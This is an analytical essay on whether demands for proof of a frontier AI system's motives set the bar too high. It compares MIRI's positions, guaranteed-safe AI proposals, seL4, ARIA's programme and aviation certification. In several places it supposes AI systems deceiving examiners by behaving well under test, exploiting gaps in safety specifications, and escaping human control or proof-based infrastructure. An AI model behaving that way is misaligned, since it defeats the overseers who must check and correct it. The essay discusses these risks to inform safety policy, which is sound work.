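# Does Requiring Proof of an AI System's Motives Set the Bar Too High?

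## The dispute over how much must be shown about an AI system's motives

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can measure what those models do far better than they can tell what the models are aiming for. Some researchers and campaigners conclude that a company should not deploy an advanced system, publicly or internally, until it can show what the system's motives are. Critics answer that supporters of this demand apply it only to AI, and that no aircraft maker, drug company or candidate for public office has ever had to meet it.

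In this dispute, an AI system's motives are whatever inside it determines which outcomes it works towards, including when nobody is checking. The word doesn't imply consciousness. A chess program has motives in this sense because it works towards a win in every game and changes its plans when the opponent gets in the way. Its motives are not disputed, because the programmers wrote down what counts as winning.

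The developers of a frontier model choose a learning algorithm and a large amount of data, and the algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, describes such systems in *The Problem* (2024) as grown rather than designed. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who likened designing the algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. This training shapes behaviour that a formula can score. According to MIRI, developers have no method for putting a particular aim into a system, or for checking afterwards that the aim is there.

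Developers infer an AI system's motives by watching what it does, reasoning from how they trained it, or examining the numbers inside it, and each method can give the wrong answer. Good behaviour in training is consistent with more than one aim, and those aims may lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. MIRI's example is the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. The comparison is loose, as MIRI partly concedes, because machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's work on reading the internal workings of neural networks, said in 2024 that the field was making progress but that it was ridiculous to conclude from this that anyone had the problem under control.

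### Who must show it, and how well

Arguments about the "burden of proof" for AI usually involve two separate questions. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing, while the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. Courts distinguish the two. A prosecutor and a civil claimant both carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant in most cases need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

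Rules for AI could combine any burden of proof with any standard of proof. A law might put the burden on developers but require only a signed summary of test results, or it might leave the burden with a regulator who could stop a release on reasonable suspicion. Demanding that companies "prove" their models safe shifts the burden to them and implicitly sets a standard as well.

Evidence about an AI system's motives is scarce, so the choice of who carries the burden of proof can decide the outcome. If nobody can currently meet the standard, whoever carries the burden will always lose, and a procedural rule will in effect determine whether the technology may exist.

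### Isolated demands for rigor

The critics' complaint takes its name from Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), a Slate Star Codex essay that is not about AI. One of its examples is an imaginary Science Czar who rules on research into the minimum wage. A team finds, at the customary level of statistical significance (p < 0.05), that minimum wages help the economy, and the Czar demands p < 0.01. The team returns with that result five years later, and he objects that the study shows only a correlation. The team then spends a decade running a randomised trial across the countries of the world, and he worries that other teams ran the same trial and never published. When somebody reports a non-significant trend, in six restaurants in Ohio, towards the minimum wage making things slightly worse, the Czar declares the question settled.

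Each of the Czar's objections was sound, as Alexander says. If the Czar had also thrown out the six restaurants, he would only have been hard to please. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies to one claim but waives for comparable ones, so nobody can detect it by examining the standard alone. Alexander checks for it by asking whether the person would apply the same argument to everything else.

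To test whether AI is held to a stricter standard, one can find cases that resemble the release of an advanced system and compare the evidence about safety or motives that people accepted there with what they demand for AI. Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. The demand to know a frontier model's motives looks absurd if the model is compared with a word processor, but looks like ordinary prudence if it is compared with an officer who will hold launch codes. A stricter standard is also not a fault if the cases differ in a way that warrants it, and few people object that nuclear reactors need more paperwork than household appliances. A defender of the strict demand can therefore show that people make the same demand elsewhere, or name the difference and argue that it matters.

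Critics of AI regulation can also fail the check. Someone who insures a house that has never burned, but refuses to believe in a catastrophe before seeing one, is reasoning much as the Czar did.

### Four demands that go by similar names

A good deal of the quarrel would go away if people said what they wanted developers to produce. At least four different demands circulate, here in order from the strictest to the most lenient:

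1. Mathematical proof that the system will not cause a given harm, which someone derives from a formal description of the system and its surroundings.
2. High confidence in the system's motives, on evidence strong enough to predict what it would do in situations that nobody has tested. Motives known this well count as verified, though the evidence could still mislead.
3. An affirmative case that the risk is acceptably low: a positive argument that the developer has to make and that others can attack. A safety case is a structured version of such an argument, for a stated use in a stated setting.
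4. A report that testers looked for danger and found none.

Accepting a clean test report instead of an affirmative case is a bigger change than it seems, because it shifts the burden of proof away from the developer. A lack of evidence counts against the developer in an affirmative case but in its favour in a clean test report. The test result therefore depends on how hard the testers looked and whether their tests could have caught the problem at all.

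An affirmative case can be made without any claim about motives. Suppose a company has a model of unknown aims check payroll sums on a computer with no network connection, and a clerk confirms every figure. The company can argue convincingly that the risk is low without knowing what the model would do with more freedom. This argument weakens as the model becomes more capable and people give it more to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the point in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by suggesting a sponge to anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous. People build advanced AI to do things a sponge cannot, and for that work it is not enough to argue that a model is weak or confined, so its motives become relevant again.

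### The 2023 argument over shifting the burden

An April 2023 exchange among AI safety researchers and their readers shows how easily the four demands can be confused with one another. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil (2023) objected that some people who test models for dangerous abilities thought it was the testers' job to find danger, and assumed a model was safe if they found none. Wasil had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy as long as ARC Evals, then a leading independent testing group, could find nothing wrong.

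Wasil gave three reasons why developers should carry the burden of proof instead, with a government body reviewing what they submit. First, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity would be a far larger loss than the gain from having safe AI some years or decades sooner. Second, tests may miss dangers, especially in a model that has an incentive to hide them, and the science of testing may not mature in time. Third, developers have more money, expertise and access to their own models than any outside auditor. Wasil pointed to medicines as an example, where the manufacturer does the research and then waits for permission to sell.

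These are good arguments about who should carry the burden of proof. Wasil was much less definite about the standard of proof, writing of confidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" but admitting that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would supply it. The only example criterion in the post was that researchers should fully, or almost fully, understand how a model makes its decisions. That is close to requiring verified motives, and much stricter than the comparison with medicines suggests.

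One reader responded to the proposal by bringing up a ban on AI development. Wasil asked what the proposal had to do with a ban, since regulating AI with the burden on developers seemed quite different from banning it. The reader replied that the most obvious meaning of the proposal was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of a model's safety would look like. The reader argued that requiring developers to prove safety makes sense when people already know which kinds of model are safe and a company only has to show that it has built one. Without that knowledge, the reader foresaw two outcomes short of a ban, both unattractive. Regulators might accept a six-thousand-page "proof" that only large firms with compliance departments could produce, or they might have developers prove something narrow that has little bearing on catastrophe, such as that a model will never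 output a racial slur.

Wasil's distinction between regulating AI and banning it is right in principle, but it holds only if some developer could meet the required standard, and the post did not name such a standard.

Another reader agreed with the norm but suggested calling it a "burden of evidence", since "proof" was unlikely ever to be the appropriate term. This reader thought the evidence would probably be a company's statement that it had put a certain amount of effort into red teaming (paying people to attack the model and provoke bad behaviour) and had found no problems. The change of word is sensible, but the example conflicts with the proposal's purpose, because Wasil had set out to replace reports that no danger had been found. Within a few comments, people who broadly agreed with one another had gone from demanding near-complete understanding of a model's decisions to demanding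 only a clean test report.

A third contribution concerned the kind of evidence required rather than its strength. Testing a finished model for deception involves a capable opponent that is trying to escape detection, whereas preventing deception during training need not. A regulator who accepted only outside tests might therefore require developers to solve the harder of the two problems. Wasil agreed that regulators should be flexible, and expected that any argument strong enough to remove reasonable doubt would draw on how the developer had trained the model.

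### Whether safety rules follow harm

In a related thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected to moving the burden of proof at all. A campaigner had written of shifting it to "its rightful place", onto AI companies, and the participant asked why that place was rightful. The participant argued that with almost every new technology, inventors had gone ahead freely, and governments had imposed controls after people had used it for a while and seen the damage, as with DDT, PCBs, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even for medicines, the United States has required manufacturers to show safety before sale only since 1938. On this view, people who want AI treated differently need to explain why it is different.

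Others replied that houses, bridges, consumer electronics and children's toys all need certification, and that the people who make a product are best placed to show that it is safe. The objector accepted the examples but argued that those rules rest on decades of experience with the technologies, and that governments wrote them only after people had been harmed.

Much of the objector's historical account is right, but it is uncomfortable as advice. The substances the objector lists did widespread damage before anyone acted, and regulating after harm works only if enough people survive the first harm to write the rules. Another participant added that engineers now identify hazards before they build, and that it would be odd to limit regulation to the habits of an earlier century.

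The thread came closer to agreement than its tone suggests. One participant proposed splitting the burden of proof. Those who are worried must first show that AI could in principle be dangerous, and then the maker of each system must show that it is safe in practice. The participant gave the example of nuclear weapons, arguing that once the theoretical case for their danger had been made, nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking their makers about accidents. The objector said that this made sense, but still opposed a general pause, which seemed to require developers to prove AI safe in the abstract rather than one system at a time. They still disagreed about whether those who were worried had shown that AI could be dangerous, and the objector thought in 2023 that most of their arguments were too theoretical to count.

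### Who asks for proof

Critics often write as though their opponents wanted a guarantee. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, objects to proposed rules for general-purpose AI because nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. It argues that the only way to rule out misuse would be to stop people from using the models directly. This is a strong reply to a demand for certainty, but it concerns what users may do with a tool such as a pen, which has no aims of its own to verify.

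Some people do ask for something like certainty. In a comment on Wasil's post, Greg Colbourn wrote that superintelligent AI would need perfect alignment with no ways to fail, and that the company should have to prove this. If small risks remained, he wrote, the world should decide democratically, for instance by a unanimous vote at the United Nations. No aircraft or medicine has passed such a test, so his position is open to the charge of isolated rigor.

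MIRI is the more important case, since its leaders have a reputation for being the most demanding people in the field. On the question-and-answer site for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because it would rest on assumptions about the physical world that might be wrong, and that it would probably not be worthwhile even if it were possible. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they think this one is too large. They compare AI to a car, and say they are asking the driver to pull over because the car is heading for a cliff, not because it has a faulty seatbelt.

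Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had put it more starkly in *AGI Ruin*. He said he was not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty that an AI would not kill everyone. He would accept a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) that carried out a decisive feat of engineering, provided the chance of its killing more than one billion people was less than fifty per cent. He added that anyone who thought he was asking for more had failed at reading comprehension.

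The figure expresses how far from success Yudkowsky believed the field to be, and is not a rule for releasing products. He thought that a team that could reach it could bring the chance of disaster under five per cent with only slightly more effort, and that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting away from near-certain death. Soares (2022), in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, adopted the same definition and pointed out that it contains no notion of certainty or proof. He doubted that anyone would be able to prove much about the relevant systems, and called it a common misconception that proofs had ever been a key part of MIRI's strategy.

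The institute's policy documents are consistent with this, though they require more than Yudkowsky's figure. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt to frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. *The Problem* says nobody should build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity), at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise proposes first building an "off switch" for AI development, and perhaps using it. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), Malo Bourgon of MIRI spoke of preventing superintelligence "until we can create it safely", and said that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development.

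Justified confidence and scientific consensus fall under the second of the four demands, high confidence, rather than the first, so the charge does not apply to them. Wasil's reader makes a stronger objection, that a standard nobody can meet is a ban. MIRI holds that no amount of testing in a safe environment can establish that a superintelligence is friendly, and that making one safe could take several generations of researchers. A developer using today's methods could not meet MIRI's standard.

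MIRI's research leaders openly put the chance of human extinction above ninety per cent if governments do not step in soon. Their case rests on the claim that the technology is probably lethal, not on missing documentation, and the burden of proof is theirs. Critics should respond by examining their evidence, and some do. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for containing so little empirical evidence. They also remark that no single text unifies the AI safety community, which helps explain why critics so often answer a stricter demand than the one their opponents make.

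Those who want a higher bar for AI than for other technologies give three reasons. The stakes are larger, because a system that escapes human control could kill everyone, while caution would delay the benefits. The harm may also be irreversible. Engineers ordinarily learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. Finally, the system may deceive its examiners by behaving well during tests, just as a person seeking power who knows he is being watched will play fair in a board game, whatever he plans to do afterwards.

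## Mathematical proof of safety

Some researchers, though not Yudkowsky and Soares, ask for a proof that an AI system is safe, and have described what it would contain. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in one well-known formal language. No AI, however intelligent, could prove a false theorem, so people could let an AI they don't trust write software and a proof that the software meets their requirements, as long as they wrote the checker themselves.

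Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into machines. Chips would run only software that came with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that came with a proof of safety. They expect that most software deployed this way would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. They concede that an AI may have to be an AGI before it can write out its own knowledge as code, and that by then it could be too late.

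They set the standard this high because they expect that a hostile and very capable system would look for the case nobody tested. Passing tests may be enough when failures are accidental. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, then there is some way to break the system, and an AGI may find it. They compare their rule to drug approval, but the comparison is poor because drug companies supply evidence from trials, not theorems. Cryptography is a better precedent because cryptographers already state what an attacker can do and prove that the attack fails.

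### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The next year, a larger group that included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell put the idea in a more general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. The guarantee may be a full proof, a proven ceiling on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that ceiling that improves with more computing. They want standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, with developers carrying the burden of proof above some level of risk. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which would need three things.

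The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the effects of anything the AI does. For the car, it would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, the weather and the car's own parts, including the uncertainty about each. Engineers can write such a model by hand when they control the surroundings. For something as complicated as an economy, they would probably need machine learning to produce it, ideally in a form that human experts could audit. Where nobody can predict what people will do, the model can include a range of possible behaviour, and the system then has to be safe across all of it.

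The safety specification then states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. For the car, it would be a rulebook in which some rules outrank others, plus a shorter set of core rules for a backup system to follow when the car meets conditions the model doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would give, from the intuitions of a panel of human judges up to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context.

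The verifier then establishes how far the AI system satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right. Ordinary testing is a weak verifier. A strong one gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is guaranteed within the model, or at least a measure of how much remains unchecked. On the road, the car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation that shows how much. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that the system stays safe within the model for n steps. The probability that the system stays safe in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand, even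 though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

### What a proof would show about motives

Both proposals would require developers to prove things about an AI system's effects, but little about its motives. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people could check a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that their guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the system. An AI that wanted power but could act only through approved plans would get the same certificate as one that wanted to help. The strictest of the four demands therefore makes it unnecessary to verify motives, at least where people can describe the dangerous effects in advance.

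A safety proof may have to address a system's motives when the effects of its outputs are too hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model used in the proof would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but to verify that, they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Without one, they can neither prove a claim about the chatbot's motives nor support it with weaker evidence.

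### The seL4 kernel

People have met a demand for literal proof at least a few times. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may do with the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, counted 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. In 2009 the group completed a proof covering 7,500 of the lines of C. The researchers wrote the proof's 200,000 lines by hand, and a computer checked them. The project took about 25 person-years, roughly twelve of which went into verifying the kernel itself.

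The seL4 group proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel requires. It follows that the kernel never crashes, and that its designers can predict exactly what it will do in every situation, including untested ones. Verified motives would give people this kind of knowledge about an AI system. The group could get it because people had written the specification and then written the code to fit it, which is not how neural networks are made.

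Even so, the proof depends on things that the group did not prove. *seL4*, the group's article in *Communications of the ACM*, assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, were correct. The researchers later extended the proof down to the machine instructions, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The developers still warn on the seL4 website that faults may remain in the start-up code, the assembly and the handling of the processor's cache, which people review by hand. They also still run tests, partly to cover code that the proof assumes is correct. Trustworthy Systems points out that users may also expect the kernel to have properties that nobody has proved.

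With those qualifications, proof seems to work very well. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Researchers testing compilers used about six years of processor time trying to make the latest version of CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, produce wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested that never did.

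### Objections and replies

The proof in the helicopter covered its software, not whether it would stay in the air. Critics of guaranteed safe AI think the approach fails because proofs about software don't establish what will happen in the physical world. No drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash, and no DNA synthesiser with a proof that nobody can use it to make smallpox, although either proof would be worth a lot of money. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that the computer's design was free of bugs for every permitted input, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a transistor might fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

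Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. Proving that a new virus was harmless might require modeling a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said this was like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised the more basic doubt that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

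Goertzel's objection is the weakest of these. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories of physics appear completely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. They admit that this doesn't resolve questions about biology. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

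They have two more general replies. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This seems right, and it is a good reason to write the model down even when it is too weak to support a guarantee. The other is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be working in a predictable world, so people should also be able to model that world accurately enough for a proof. But the AI would need to find only one weakness, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI could also correct its plan as it went along, which isn't possible with a proof completed beforehand.

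"Harm" also has no agreed formal definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed some, but people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints or injuries. But measures tend to become less reliable when they are made targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law, and a capable planner would be likely to exploit any gap between the stand-in and actual harm. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety need formal goals as well, and that AI can help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. They also point to narrower tasks. A rule that a machine must never make any DNA sequence on a given list can be stated precisely, although nobody can yet do this for a rule that it must never make anything dangerous.

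Even a precise specification leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not describe. A proof that nobody can break into a program also doesn't show that the program can't harm other systems. It could send a series of ordinary-looking requests that set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the proof would need to describe the other system, including the bug.

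Proponents reply that engineers should design new infrastructure that can be proven safe, starting with the chips that AI runs on, rather than try to verify the world as it is. They accept that the years before this infrastructure was in place would be dangerous. Their goal is more modest and more plausible than proving that an AGI is safe, but an AI that built its own equipment somewhere out of reach would escape the infrastructure's constraints.

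### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, the labour of proof was a sufficient objection to requiring it. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took 27 person-years, and notes that nobody could secure a power grid at that rate. AI has changed this quickly. She cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Given only the specification, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, in *Proofs Promptly*, describe AI agents writing thousands of lines of machine-checked code.

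Ammann points to an earlier example of the same skill in pure mathematics. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The labour of writing proofs is no longer a good argument against guaranteed safety.

AI safety lacks the kind of agreed statement that a mathematical theorem has. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than two. A mathematician can confirm that a formal version has the same meaning, then leave the proof to proof-checking software. Nobody has written an equivalent statement for "this system will not do serious harm", and AI cannot prove one until it exists, however good AI becomes at finding proofs.

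A much smaller case shows how easily a true theorem can leave out something important. Ammann describes a team that used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used file compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The theorem is useful, but it doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. That omission is easy to spot because everyone knows what compression is for. An omission in a specification for an AI system that runs a company would be much harder to see, and the system might have reasons to exploit it.

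Developers might ask AI to write the specifications too. The agents in *Proofs Promptly* inferred some from existing code, but a specification inferred this way can include the code's mistakes. And if the question is whether people can trust an AI system, letting that system decide what counts as safe defeats the purpose.

### The programme at ARIA

David Dalrymple set up the largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 as a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verified the AI's proposed actions. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams that would develop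 quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings.

ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. It cancelled the part meant to train specialised AI systems because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of work on physical applications. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that this assumption proved false. ARIA let the existing projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

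The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on subjects such as containing AI agents and protecting the code in Android phones. This focus makes sense given the objections, because people can write exact specifications for software and the proofs about seL4 have already held up against attackers. It is also a retreat from the original question. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, a political problem that better mathematics would not solve. She also wrote that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is now paying for tools to help people read and question these.

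## Aircraft and medicines

Aircraft and medicines have to meet a high standard before people use them, although critics of strict rules for AI are right that neither comes with a proof of safety. Some of these critics wrongly conclude that no technology has ever had to meet such a standard. Aircraft makers have to argue for a level of safety so high that nobody could check it by flying. Drug companies have to run experiments that may keep their own product off the market.

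### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, ranks failures by their effects. The worst, called catastrophic, would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the rules for large airliners. The maker must show that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire working life of all the aircraft of that type. This corresponds to an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The maker must also show that no single failure could cause such a condition, and normally has to assume that any single failure will happen.

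The figure comes from British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that its systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. This exacting standard therefore rests on an accident record, a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

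It still allows for some disasters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one failure of this kind, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### How makers argue for the number

Engineers first list what the aircraft's systems do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The more severe the consequences, the less likely the failure must be. They then use a diagram called a fault tree to trace each catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also work out what would happen if each part broke.

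Next they add failure rates for the parts, taken from tests and from service. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a hidden fault in a backup, which has a one in 1,000 chance of being present on any given flight, and a breakdown of the main system, which has a one in a million chance per hour. Multiplying these chances gives one in a billion per hour, although nobody has observed the system for a billion hours.

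The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so engineers spend much of their effort looking for ways they might not be. One bursting tyre may cut two hydraulic lines that run through the same bay. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also consider fires, bird strikes and lightning, and look for mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect both the main system and its backup. For simple, conventional equipment, the maker may rely on the service history of similar systems if it can show that they are similar.

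The FAA doesn't treat the result as a measurement because data on parts are too imprecise, and a calculated figure within a factor of three of the target can pass. Meeting the target is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes, so the maker has to argue in words that a crew will notice a fault and respond in time.

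### What testing can show

A statistical result called the rule of three explains why makers argue in this roundabout way. If something fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a tester who has seen no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than about 3/n.

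To support a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone, a maker would need 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a thousand.

Multiplying failure rates avoids the problem for physical parts, but not for software, which never wears out. A program fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and every copy contains that mistake from the first day, so three computers running the same program will fail together.

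In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy of the system, the wait was more than 1.1 million years, and with 10,000 copies it was 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing didn't help enough, because the rarest bugs take the longest to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

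One popular remedy was to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions, and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

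Butler and Finelli also showed how a long clean record can be misleading. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in ten million, a team could test for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. If the team then assumed the versions failed independently, it would claim that the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

A maker's past success with its methods also gives only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose way of writing software had produced a sufficiently reliable product every time so far. Without other evidence, the probability that the next product will also succeed after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent, which is encouraging but far below what an airliner needs.

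Aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and looks instead for disciplined development, in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and verify that the design meets it. The industry standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). Meeting them is a reason to think that faults are rare, and the regulator infers from this that failures will be rare too.

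Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, bluntly paraphrased an earlier edition of that standard: regulators require a very low failure probability, know that nobody can demonstrate it, and certify by some other, insufficient method. Twenty years after first making the argument, they thought it still held. Faster computers had allowed far more simulated testing, but left doubt about whether the simulations were right. Others have concluded from the same facts that regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration nobody could give.

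Software certification is the part of aviation most like AI, and it is weaker than aviation's reputation suggests. Neural networks are even harder to certify, because the 71 objectives assume that an inspector can trace code back to written requirements. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems can be analysed only if engineers design them for analysis, which developers of frontier models do not do.

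### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a certification argument can fail even when the regulator has decades of practice. Boeing put larger engines on an airliner whose first version dated from 1967, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail's stabiliser to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle.

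Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The FAA allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and its rule that no single failure may cause the outcome applies only to catastrophic ones. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, correct it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow a known procedure for switching off the stabiliser's motor.

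Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. In flight, a false reading from that sensor also shook the captain's control column, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157 people. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, but investigators found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

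Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its own pilots took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports this test and finds that Boeing had not told the FAA about it and that no rule required Boeing to do so. Some of the people checking the aircraft on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees.

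According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the reliance on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement, but Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied. The majority staff pointed out that if they were right, that was worse news for the system, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

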